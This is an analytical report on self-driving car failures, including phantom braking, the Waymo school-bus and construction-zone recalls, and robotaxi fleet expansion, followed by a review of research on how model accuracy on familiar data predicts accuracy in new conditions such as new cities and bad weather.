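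If the danger scores in those crossing scenes followed the bell-curve model, hazards would average about 3 and the threshold would be about 2.3. Lowering the threshold enough to halve the misses would then roughly triple the false alarms, to 3.5%. In separate trials where a vehicle ahead braked, the same system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. A single miss rate for the whole system would have hidden this difference. The braking-vehicle trials included only 18 harmless cases, too few to learn much about false alarms.

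The same doubt applies to Tesla's 2022 updates. NHTSA says only that they targeted aspects of the programming that affect unexpected deceleration. They might have improved the system's recognition of shadows, which would probably have reduced false alarms without more misses, or they might have required stronger evidence before braking. NHTSA's closing document gives no figures for missed obstacles before and after the updates, so the fall in complaints is not evidence that the cars became less likely to hit something.

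Under the sorting test, if a phantom-braking incident leads engineers to improve the car's detection, and the improvement would also have prevented a later collision with an obstacle, the collision is a magnified failure. If the plausible response was instead to raise the braking threshold, that change would not have prevented the collision and might have caused it. In that case, the minor incident was a poor warning, even though both errors involved the same braking decision.

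The model also leaves out hazards that the software hardly recognises. If an unfamiliar kind of obstacle has an average score of 1, the car misses it 84% of the time with a threshold of 2 and 98% with a threshold of 3. Improvements that raise the scores of familiar obstacles may not raise the score of this one. Phantom braking does not reveal such obstacles, because false alarms depend on the scores of harmless scenes.

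### When needless braking causes the crash

Phantom braking can also cause a severe crash directly, if a vehicle behind can't stop in time. In that case, the severe failure is a larger version of the minor one. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) initially treated false braking as harmless in its safety calculation, then noted that a proper estimate would need the distance to other vehicles, their braking and the harm at each impact speed.

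A simple version of that estimate shows why most phantom braking ends without a collision. If the car behind starts braking after a delay and then brakes exactly as the first car did, the gap shrinks by

speed lost × delay.

If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car that brakes and loses 20 miles per hour shortens the gap between them by about 13 metres. At 65 miles per hour, a car following one second behind has a gap of 29 metres, so it does not hit the car in front. NHTSA similarly found that the braking in the Tesla complaints did not shorten the gap enough to cause a collision. Avoiding a collision depends partly on the driver of the braking car pressing the accelerator before it loses more speed.

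The best-known possible exception happened on 24 November 2022, when a Tesla Model S changed lanes on San Francisco's Bay Bridge and braked abruptly. Eight vehicles crashed and nine people were hurt, including a two-year-old with an abrasion and a bruise. The Intercept (2023) obtained the police report and video of the crash. In the report, the driver said he had been using Full Self-Driving. He said the car signalled left, braked and slowed to a stop in the next lane, in the path of the vehicle behind.

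The evidence that the software was responsible is weak. California Highway Patrol could not confirm that Full Self-Driving was active (ABC7 News, *Tesla 'full self-driving' triggered 8-car crash on Bay Bridge, driver tells police*, 2022). Federal data later showed that a driver-assistance system had been on within 30 seconds of the crash (McFarland, *Tesla-induced pileup involved driver-assist tech, government data reveals*), but the driver could have switched it off and braked in that time. Some Tesla owners and experts told KTVU that human error might have been the cause (*Tesla full self-driving system put to the test after Bay Bridge crash*). The station tried to recreate the crash in the same lane and similar traffic, but a single drive in a different model could not settle the cause.

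Accounts of the braking differ too. The car slowed from about 55 miles per hour to about 20, according to the police report as described by InsideEVs, but its speed at the time of the crash was 7 miles per hour in the federal data. With the federal figure, the gap formula gives a loss of about 32 metres, more than the 25 metres between cars one second apart at 55 miles per hour. The lane change made matters worse because the driver behind had no chance to set a safe gap.

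The Bay Bridge crash also differs from the usual complaints, in which the cars stayed in their lanes and kept moving, and the drivers overrode the braking. If the Tesla's software did cause the crash, it may have been carrying out a different manoeuvre for a different reason. The crash remains unsorted under the sorting test because nobody has publicly established the mechanism. It doesn't contradict NHTSA's count of no collisions in the phantom-braking investigation, which covered only the Model 3 and Model Y. Claims Journal (2022) reported that the car in the crash was a 2021 Model S.

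The Honda reports are better evidence that needless braking can injure people. For the CR-V and Accord, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 incidents with an alleged injury, so at least 46 of the incidents involved no reported crash, and the braking itself may have hurt the occupants. For the Insight and Passport, TFLcar reported three crashes, two with alleged injuries and none fatal. All of these reports are allegations, and the dispute over whether the braking was normal applies to them too.

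The Hyundai recall most clearly connects minor events with more serious ones. One owner's complaint led the company to start investigating in January 2025, and its staff reproduced the sudden braking that June. By the time it decided on a recall in May 2026, it had 376 reports, four of which described a Hyundai being rear-ended by a vehicle following closely. The crashes allegedly injured four people, and Hyundai knew of no deaths.

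If some of the harmless reports came before the four crashes, those crashes were magnified failures by the sorting test, because the harmless incidents gave Hyundai a reason to retune the software, and retuning it would probably have prevented the crashes. Hyundai's recall filing with NHTSA doesn't date the crashes, so the order isn't certain. The repair changes when the car brakes and how close it gets to the vehicle ahead, to match what drivers expect. That should reduce rear-end crashes of this kind, but the filing doesn't estimate how many frontal crashes the original software would have prevented that the retuned software won't.

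## New cities, new road types and larger fleets

The phantom-braking complaints concerned fixed groups of cars that their owners could drive almost anywhere. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, are still adding cars, cities and types of road. More miles on the same kind of road reveal rare events sooner, and new places change which events occur. Incident counts can rise for either reason, so a rise alone doesn't show whether driving has become more dangerous per mile.

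### More miles and different miles

Suppose a fleet meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, and its weekly mileage grows from one million to ten million on the same kind of road.

| | One million miles a week | Ten million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises per million miles | 1 | 1 |
| Average time between surprises | One week | 17 hours |
| Chance that a surprise that arises once in 100 million miles appears within a year | 41% | 99% |
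| Average number of incidents, during an eight-week repair, from a fault that shows once in 5 million miles | 1.6 | 16 |

The larger fleet is no more dangerous per mile, though it could be in the news ten times as often. Its operator learns about rare faults much sooner, but each fault also causes ten times as many incidents while engineers repair it, unless the company keeps its cars off the affected roads.

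Ten million miles a week is a realistic figure. Waymo's cars drove about 2 million miles a week in late 2025 (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025), or roughly 650 miles for each of about 3,070 cars. A headline in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions reported plans for a fleet of 20,000. At the same mileage per car, that fleet would drive about 13 million miles a week.

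New places can change the incident rate itself. Suppose a fault causes one incident in 100 million miles in a company's present cities but one in 2 million miles in a new city. If a tenth of the driving moves to the new city, the average rises to one incident in 17 million miles, nearly six times the old rate. The company could not have predicted this from its earlier incident record. An easier city would lower the average in the same way.

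Koopman pictures training data from dry days and wet days as two clusters of points. A damp road after the rain has stopped lies between them, and the software might treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen road lies far outside both, so the software has no basis for a response.

Winter weather therefore separates the effect of new cities from the effect of more mileage. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* lists San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Phoenix and Atlanta as Waymo's cities in December 2025, with plans for two dozen more. None of the five has long, snowy winters, so ten times the mileage there would add little experience of packed snow, while a single winter in a northern city would add a great deal. A failure on snow might then be new in the company's logs, even though snow is a highly foreseeable hazard.

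A software update can also raise the failure rate without any expansion, and this is part of what happened when Waymo's cars began driving past school buses.

### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving round one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)). According to the agency's later letter to Waymo, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and turned left across its front, close to children who were getting off. It then continued past the stop arm on the other side of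 the bus.

Atlanta's school district reported six such incidents between May and 11 November 2025. In at least three of them, the car crossed a double yellow line to get round the bus. The Austin school district had counted 19 by 19 November. In one of those, a Waymo drove past the bus moments after a pupil had crossed in front of the car, while the pupil was still in the road. None of these incidents injured anyone.

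Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A version released on 20 August, and widely used from mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo changed the software so that staying still for the bus took priority, and installed the update on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

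The fault involved a new mechanism with a familiar trigger, because the system began making different forecasts for a feature that had caused no such trouble before. The size of Waymo's fleet helped expose the fault, as Waymo linked 12 citations to it between 25 September and 14 November. The company's move into new cities didn't create it.

The August software can't have caused every incident. The first one in Atlanta happened in May. Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating an increase in how often cars passed buses, which implies that some cars were already passing them. By 19 November, the two school districts had reported 25 incidents, about twice the number of citations that Waymo linked to the fault. The comparison is rough, since the fault could have caused incidents that led to no citation.

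After the update, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). To check this, outsiders would need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus, a figure NHTSA had requested on 3 December. CBS News reported that Austin's 20th citation came after the update. The Austin total later reached at least 24, including at least four after the update, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, which summarises an article in The Verge. On 19 January 2026, for example, a Waymo passed a bus while children were waiting to cross.

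The Austin district also tried to help Waymo improve the software. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo described the work as a joint collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions". Koopman cites this attempt as a failure. Recordings of bus lights could help a car that can't tell whether the signals are on, but they wouldn't have fixed the August fault, in which cars had already stopped for the bus and then gave priority to clearing the road. The attempt may have failed because some incidents had causes that such recordings couldn't address.

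On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the repair had worked. The agency said in its notice that most of the incidents identified in the original investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

That majority is weaker evidence against the repair than it seems, because the faulty version was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while nearly a year passed between the update and the query. If there were two incidents a week during those nine weeks and one a week over the next 25 weeks of school, the repair would have halved the rate, yet 25 of the 43 incidents would have come after it. NHTSA's notice gives no counts, and the agency has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

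Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026. This suggests that its later changes helped, but doesn't prove that the incidents stopped. The first known event from the August fault led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Austin's police described catching violations through the school district's stop-arm video programme, so a district with fewer cameras could have the same problem and a much lower count. Federal crash reports would contain none of these events, because the cars hit nothing.

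Waymo argued in its recall filing that its sensors could still detect people while a car was passing a bus. But a bus can hide a child until the last moment, so even perfect perception would not have made passing safe unless the car also stayed very slow. If a child stepped out 5 metres ahead of a car passing at 20 miles per hour, the car would hit the child at about 19 miles per hour, assuming a half-second delay and the braking rate used earlier. At 5 miles per hour, the speed to which the car had slowed in the first known event from the August fault, it would stop in less than 2 metres.

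No severe crash has come from these incidents, so they aren't evidence for either thesis. (The Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica had no bus in front of it, and the child had got out of a car.) If a Waymo seriously injured a child while passing a stopped bus, the trigger would not be new. Whether the crash was a larger version of a minor failure would still depend on its mechanism, and the incidents so far have had more than one.

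### Remote assistance as a safeguard and a source of error

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils on the opposite side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Four human drivers had passed the bus while the Waymo waited, and another followed the Waymo past it.

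The software responded correctly at first, and better than the four drivers did. The assistant's wrong answer then turned a safe stop into a violation. Under the sorting test, that mistake is part of the system's failure mechanism. This mechanism differs from the one in the recall, so the incident doesn't show that the November repair failed.

In Austin, the car detected that it needed help and could have waited longer safely. The assistant either misunderstood the scene or gave the wrong answer, and the NTSB hasn't yet explained why.

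Koopman warns that a car may have no way to catch an assistant's mistake, for example if the car asks whether a traffic light is red and gets the wrong answer. At a stopped school bus, where waiting does little harm, the company could require two assistants to agree before the car passes. If each were wrong once in 100 answers, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. The real improvement would be smaller, because both would see the same video and could be misled by the same glare or poor angle.

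The risk was foreseeable. In its letter of 3 December, more than five weeks before this incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised wider concerns about companies' use of remote assistants.

Remote assistance can also fail because too many cars need it at once. This may have happened in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when many Waymos stopped at dark junctions. Koopman uses a power cut as his example of why companies need spare remote staff. A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly the staff could fall behind.

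Suppose 20 assistants serve 1,000 robotaxis and each request takes one minute. On a normal day each car asks for help every two hours, so the assistants receive about eight requests a minute and can answer 20. In a power cut, each car reaches a junction with no working traffic lights after every five minutes of driving and asks for help. The queue grows until the average car waits about 45 minutes after every five minutes of driving. With ten assistants, the wait would be about 95 minutes. A company that improves its software may decide it needs fewer assistants per car, which saves money on normal days but makes this kind of queue longer.

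Logs from normal days would contain many similar requests, each answered within a minute or so, but no queue. If a queue like this held up the cars in San Francisco, the failure required a new combination of dark signals and a shortage of assistants. It was still foreseeable, because power cuts are familiar and companies already simulate broken traffic equipment, according to Tech Brew. A robotaxi stopped at a city junction is unlikely to kill anyone directly. The greater danger is that dozens of them could delay fire engines and ambulances during an emergency, and crash statistics would not include that harm.

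### Flooded roads and freeway construction

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The water was too deep to cross safely. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on.

Koopman uses flooding as an example of something that may be missing from training data. In this case, perception seems to have worked, and the failure was in what the car did next. The software could already flag a flooded lane as potentially impassable, so the engineers had presumably considered the hazard. Waymo says the defect occurs only on higher-speed roads. Its filing doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that a sudden stop on a fast road can cause a rear-end crash, as with phantom braking.

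Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It recalled 3,791 vehicles, but NHTSA noted that the company had not yet supplied a final remedy. The restriction reduces the risk but does not change how the cars behave in water. It works only if the weather data and maps identify the dangerous roads in time, so a car that meets an unexpected flood could still make the same mistake.

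Waymo had been less willing to restrict service around school buses. Austin's school district asked it to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem. Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district's proposal would have suspended service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, which is a much larger restriction than avoiding flood-prone roads in heavy rain. It would also have protected children from any faults that nobody had yet identified.

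The freeway failures began on 11 April 2026, when a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone. Five more such events followed on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. These details come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles and describes no collisions or injuries.

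Construction zones had already been a problem for Waymo. An earlier NHTSA investigation of the company, closed in July 2025, had examined cars entering construction zones, among other behaviour, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Freeways mainly increased the potential harm, because a car at 65 miles per hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of one at 25. If one of these cars had killed a road worker, the crash would probably have been a magnified failure, provided that a fix prompted by the earlier incidents would also have worked on freeways.

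A company may also have little time between a first warning and a repeat. Waymo's field safety committee began its review on 20 April, nine days after the first event and one day after the next five. It then restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how cars learned about closures and responded to them. Those measures did not prevent the Bay Area events a month later, perhaps because they dealt mainly with planned closures. Waymo blamed the Bay Area events on software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

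The final repair was broader than the earlier one. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car whenever it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down should help with unfamiliar layouts of cones and signs as well as those that caused the recall. The recall filing contains no test results showing how well the repair works. Waymo resumed freeway service on 25 June.

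The 13 freeway events also amount to fewer than 13 independent observations. Five happened in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another, and the cars ran closely related software. A larger fleet can make the same mistake several times before anyone has reviewed the first instance.

The most harmful freeway failure, the October 2025 crash near the Golden Gate Bridge, began with a routing error. The Waymo stopped in a traffic lane, which was dangerous because the vehicles around it were moving fast. On a quiet street, the same stop might have caused only a short delay.

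### Koopman's warning and the operators' record

Koopman argues that more cars driving more miles in more cities will meet more edge cases, and that recent robotaxi news shows this happening. This is almost certainly right about the number of edge cases, but it doesn't mean the cars are becoming more dangerous per mile.

Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. At the reported rate, Waymo's cars would have nine serious-injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. Over ten times that distance, Waymo's cars would have 90 and human drivers would have 1,000. Koopman's concern about rising numbers and Waymo's claim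 to be safer could therefore both be correct.

These results are averages over the roads and software versions that Waymo has used so far. They are good evidence about familiar driving in those cities, but weaker evidence about freeways or snow. They also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurt nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus.

Staged expansion is meant to reduce the danger by exposing a small number of cars to new conditions first. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo started with a limited number of cars in June 2024 and expanded by early 2025. The company says it learns from its driving logs and from simulated weather, junctions and unusual behaviour. A small first stage limits the harm from a bad fault and should reveal common faults, but it can easily miss moderately rare ones.

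The August 2025 software, which was widely deployed about four weeks after its release, shows the problem. Suppose a tenth of the fleet used it during those four weeks and drove 800,000 miles. The fleet received the 12 citations over the next eight weeks or so, while driving about 16 million miles, which implies one citation per 1.3 million miles or so. At that rate, the first stage would have had a 55% chance of producing no such citation. A longer first stage would have helped. So would testing specifically with school buses, which takes far fewer miles because engineers can choose the situation.

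The August fault is poor evidence for Koopman's suspicion that end-to-end systems are especially hard to correct. Waymo traced the fault to an interaction between a change in prediction and a named feature, and deployed a fix within weeks of finding it. This resembles an ordinary fault between two parts of a staged system, even if one of them was learned.

The later incidents might support Koopman's explanation, depending on their causes. If NHTSA finds that cars kept misreading bus signals after Waymo retrained them on the Austin recordings, retraining failed and his explanation would become more plausible. If most of the later incidents came from wrong answers by remote assistants or from separate planning rules, the repairs would have failed for reasons that have little to do with end-to-end learning.

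## Whether errors on unfamiliar data follow errors on familiar data

A robotaxi company about to enter a new city knows how often its software makes mistakes in the cities where it already operates. If those mistakes predicted the ones it would make in the new city, the company could use its record as a warning. Researchers can test this in a more controlled way than an operator can, because they can train hundreds of neural networks on one dataset and test them all on another. They call data that resemble the training data in-distribution, or familiar, and data that differ systematically from the training data out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar.

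### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, ran the largest early test of this kind, with more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on unfamiliar data. In most of the tests the points formed a nearly straight line, although older theory only set wide limits on where they could fall. Old and new types of model mostly fell on the same line, and more training data or longer training moved a model along it.

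The table gives some of the results. *R*² is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos of animals and vehicles | CIFAR-10.2, new photos collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photos with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos | ImageNet-V2, new photos collected in a similar way | 0.996 |
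| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos from fixed cameras | Photos from cameras in other places | 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet, 0.54 for others |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photos with random noise | 0.44 |

The line is straight only on a probit scale. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a gain of one percentage point means much more at 98% than at 60%. The probit of an accuracy is the value *x* for which Φ(*x*) equals that accuracy, where Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier for phantom braking. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3.

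Suppose that a set of driving networks follows the invented line

probit(unfamiliar accuracy) = 0.8 × probit(familiar accuracy) − 0.7,

and that one scene in 100 is unfamiliar.

| Familiar accuracy | Familiar error rate | Unfamiliar error rate | Share of all errors that come from unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 27% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% | 12% | 11% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3.8% | 28% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 1.1% | 54% |

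In a hypothetical example, raising accuracy on familiar data from 95% to 99% cuts errors on that data fivefold, but cuts errors on unfamiliar data only from about 27% to 12%. Lines fitted to real results can be similar. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted a line for CIFAR-10.2 with a slope of 0.77 and a constant of −0.29, so the same improvement would cut errors on unfamiliar data from about 16% to 7%.

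Networks that perform well on ordinary data also perform well on unfamiliar data, which at first seems to support the view that the worst failures are larger versions of minor ones. But in the invented example, unfamiliar scenes cause a growing share of the errors as the software improves. If errors were equally likely to be severe in either kind of scene, more than half of the best networks' severe failures would occur in scenes unlike their training data. Those failures might still share a mechanism with minor ones, since the line doesn't show what causes errors.

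### Why the line appears and when it breaks

Miller and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Picture two classes of image as two round clouds of points with a flat boundary between them. If the centre of each cloud lies *s* times the cloud's spread from the boundary, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(*s*). Now suppose the unfamiliar data bring the clouds closer together, multiplying that distance by *α*, and multiply the spread by *γ*. Accuracy becomes Φ(*αs*/*γ*), so

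probit(unfamiliar accuracy) = (*α*/*γ*) × probit(familiar accuracy).

Every classifier's probit shrinks by the same factor, so all the classifiers fall on one line. The clouds may also move in a random direction, but this hardly matters when each image has thousands of dimensions, because a random direction is then almost parallel to any boundary drawn without knowledge of that direction. The explanation is incomplete because it doesn't produce a constant like the −0.7 above.

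The line relating errors on familiar data to errors on unfamiliar data can fail badly if an adversary who knows the classifier picks the direction in which the data shifts. Severe crashes resemble this case in one respect. Nobody chose the situations to defeat the software, but investigators study them because the software failed in them, so they aren't a random sample of unfamiliar situations.

Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 photos weakened the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, as the table shows. When Miller and colleagues used noise that varied in the same pattern as the photos, *R*² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The worst exception was Camelyon17, in which models look for tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing,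 to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a different and usually broader dataset, had mixed effects. Pretrained networks that were then trained further on the familiar data stayed on the same line as the other networks for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, but followed a different line for the wildlife photos. Miller and colleagues suggest that those networks may have learned from ImageNet to cope with more camera angles. A driving network pretrained on video from many countries might likewise do better in a new city than we would expect from its score at home.

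### Checking the line without labels

Without labelled images from a new city, an operator can't tell whether accuracy there will follow accuracy on familiar data, as it did with fog, or not, as with Camelyon17. Baek and colleagues found a partial solution by measuring how often two networks gave the same answer, which requires no labels. They plotted agreement on familiar data against agreement on unfamiliar data. When accuracy followed a tight line, agreement did too, with almost the same slope and intercept. On Camelyon17 both lines fitted poorly, with an *R*² of 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement.

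A company could therefore have human drivers record video in the new city, run several networks on it and plot their agreement. If the points formed a tight line with a slope of 0.8 and a constant of −0.7, the company would estimate that a network with 95% accuracy at home would score about 73% in the new city. Where the points formed a tight line, Baek and colleagues' estimates were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy on average. The matching slopes appeared only for neural networks, and nobody has fully explained them.

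Later work supports the method's usefulness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) used agreement between networks to predict accuracy on two unfamiliar datasets, and the predictions had rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 with the true accuracies. The networks' confidence had become unreliable on both datasets, so agreement can be informative even when confidence isn't. But networks trained on the same streets can make the same mistakes. If they all fail to detect the same strange obstacle, they will agree perfectly despite being wrong.

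### Curved and inverse relations

Misleading associations in the training data are one reason models share blind spots. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of training photos in which most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, so a network can score well by using the background. Liang, Mao and colleagues trained 500 models for each dataset, and the common pairings typically made up 90% of the familiar data but only half of the unfamiliar data.

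Two invented networks show what can happen.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on common pairings | 90% | 98% |
| Accuracy on rare pairings | 70% | 40% |
| Familiar accuracy (90% common, 10% rare) | 88% | 92% |
| Unfamiliar accuracy (half common, half rare) | 80% | 69% |

Network B scores higher on familiar data and lower on unfamiliar data because it relies more on the background. Liang and colleagues found a curved relation between accuracy on the common and rare groups, and over part of the range, better accuracy on the common group came with worse accuracy on the rare one. The relation curved much less when the training data contained no misleading association. With misleading associations, estimates based on agreement were too high. If nearly all the pedestrians in a driving dataset were on crosswalks, a network might learn to depend on the painted stripes, and testing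 it on more crosswalks wouldn't reveal this dependence.

Lower error on unfamiliar data can also come with higher error on familiar data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) retrained the last layer of pretrained networks on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, partly with a method that encourages varied solutions. Some of the resulting models were more accurate on images from the new hospital but less accurate on images from the familiar ones. Inverse patterns appeared to some extent on four of five other datasets. A company that always releases the version that scores highest on familiar data could therefore discard one that would perform better on unfamiliar data.

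*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data can become negatively correlated when the training data are noisy, for example because some labels are wrong, and the images contain many irrelevant details. The paper proves a version of this result for simple linear classifiers and demonstrates the effect on real data. Street images contain many irrelevant details and people make mistakes when they label them, so the same negative correlation could occur in driving, although this doesn't show that it does.

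Choosing a model is also difficult after engineers have tried to remove a misleading association. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that scores on held-out familiar data consistently overestimated final performance and sometimes led to the wrong choice of model when the misleading feature was complex. One cause was a shortage of examples from rare groups, since a model can classify both correctly by luck when there are only two.

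### Weather and sensor faults

None of the early tests used driving data. Recent work on the two main perception tasks generally confirms that models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data, though nearly all of them lose a lot of accuracy on it. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 61 object detectors and 76 segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. It scored each model by its worst result under artificial fog, snow, blur and similar changes, and found that models with higher scores on unaltered images tended to have higher worst scores.

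The main results come from everyday photos, though the segmentation tests also included a set of street scenes. All the detectors failed almost completely under some kinds of fog and motion blur. Some that did reasonably well on clean images did very badly on altered ones when they used a smaller or older network to extract features. Scores on clean and altered images are related, but a buyer who looked only at clean images would expect far too much of the better detectors.

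Object detectors can perform much worse in common driving conditions that were missing from their training data. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin and Das (2026) trained detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Performance fell by up to 63% at night. Because the researchers deliberately left night scenes out of the training data, the result measures the effect of omitting a condition from training, rather than how well today's robotaxis detect objects in the dark.

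Some studies report a weak relation because they measure something other than errors on unfamiliar data. In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors that combine cameras and lidar under 16 kinds of simulated problems, such as snow, failed cameras and missing laser beams. They concluded that robustness, measured as the share of its score on clean data that a detector keeps, doesn't strongly correlate with the clean score. Multiplying that share by the clean score gives the detector's average score under the simulated problems, and using this average instead raises the correlation from about 0.5 to about 0.7. With six detectors, either correlation could easily be due to chance.

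The difference matters more for the four models in the same study that build a map of the street from sensor data. HIMap kept 50% of its clean score, the lowest share of the four, while MapTR kept 56%. But HIMap's clean score was so much higher that it still averaged more under the simulated faults, at 37 compared with MapTR's 35. HIMap is therefore "less robust" than MapTR if robustness means the share of its score a model keeps, but not if it means how well the model still works.

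### Moving to a new city

Results from new cities are rarer than they seem. nuScenes, a public dataset that many driving researchers use, contains recordings from Boston and Singapore. *CityGen* (2026) points out that the standard nuScenes test uses both cities for training and evaluation, so a good score doesn't show that a network trained in one city would work in the other.

Studies that train and test planners in different cities find that some improvements carry over. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) trained a planner further on three of four cities and tested it on the fourth. The extra training improved the planner in the held-out city every time, including when that city was Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Planners that did better in the cities they were trained on therefore also did better in the unfamiliar one, at least on recorded traffic that doesn't react to what the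 planner does.

Driving software still loses some performance in a new city, and local experience can reduce that loss. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), researchers moved driving software from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh. Versions they adapted to the new city did substantially better than the unadapted one, even though the adaptation used no recordings of local human drivers.

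The size of the loss depends heavily on which error is measured. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained an end-to-end system called SparseDrive only on data from Boston and tested it in three parts of Singapore. It measured path error, which is the average distance between the system's planned path and the human driver's, and collision rate, which is the share of planned paths that would have hit something.

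| Place | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

Path error roughly doubled, while the collision rate rose by a factor of 10 to 51. Those factors are uncertain because the Boston collision rate is so low that it probably rests on very few events. The comparison between Queenstown and One-North doesn't depend on Boston. Their path errors are almost equal, but the collision rate in One-North is more than four times as high, a difference that path error alone would not have predicted.

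*RoCA* (2025) compared two end-to-end driving systems, UniAD and PARA-Drive, on the full nuScenes test set and on a harder subset of it. PARA-Drive did better on both sets. Each system's path error was about two-thirds higher on the harder subset, but UniAD's collision rate barely rose, from 0.45% to 0.47%, and PARA-Drive's fell slightly. A larger average path error therefore doesn't reliably mean more collisions.

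### Rare scenarios in simulation

Recorded traffic can't show what happens after a car makes a mistake, because the car being tested never moves. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, instead tested seven learned driving models in a simulator, on 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something unfamiliar to the models, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian. A hand-written driving program with exact information about the scene succeeded on 95% of the unfamiliar routes, so nearly all of them could be driven.

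| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
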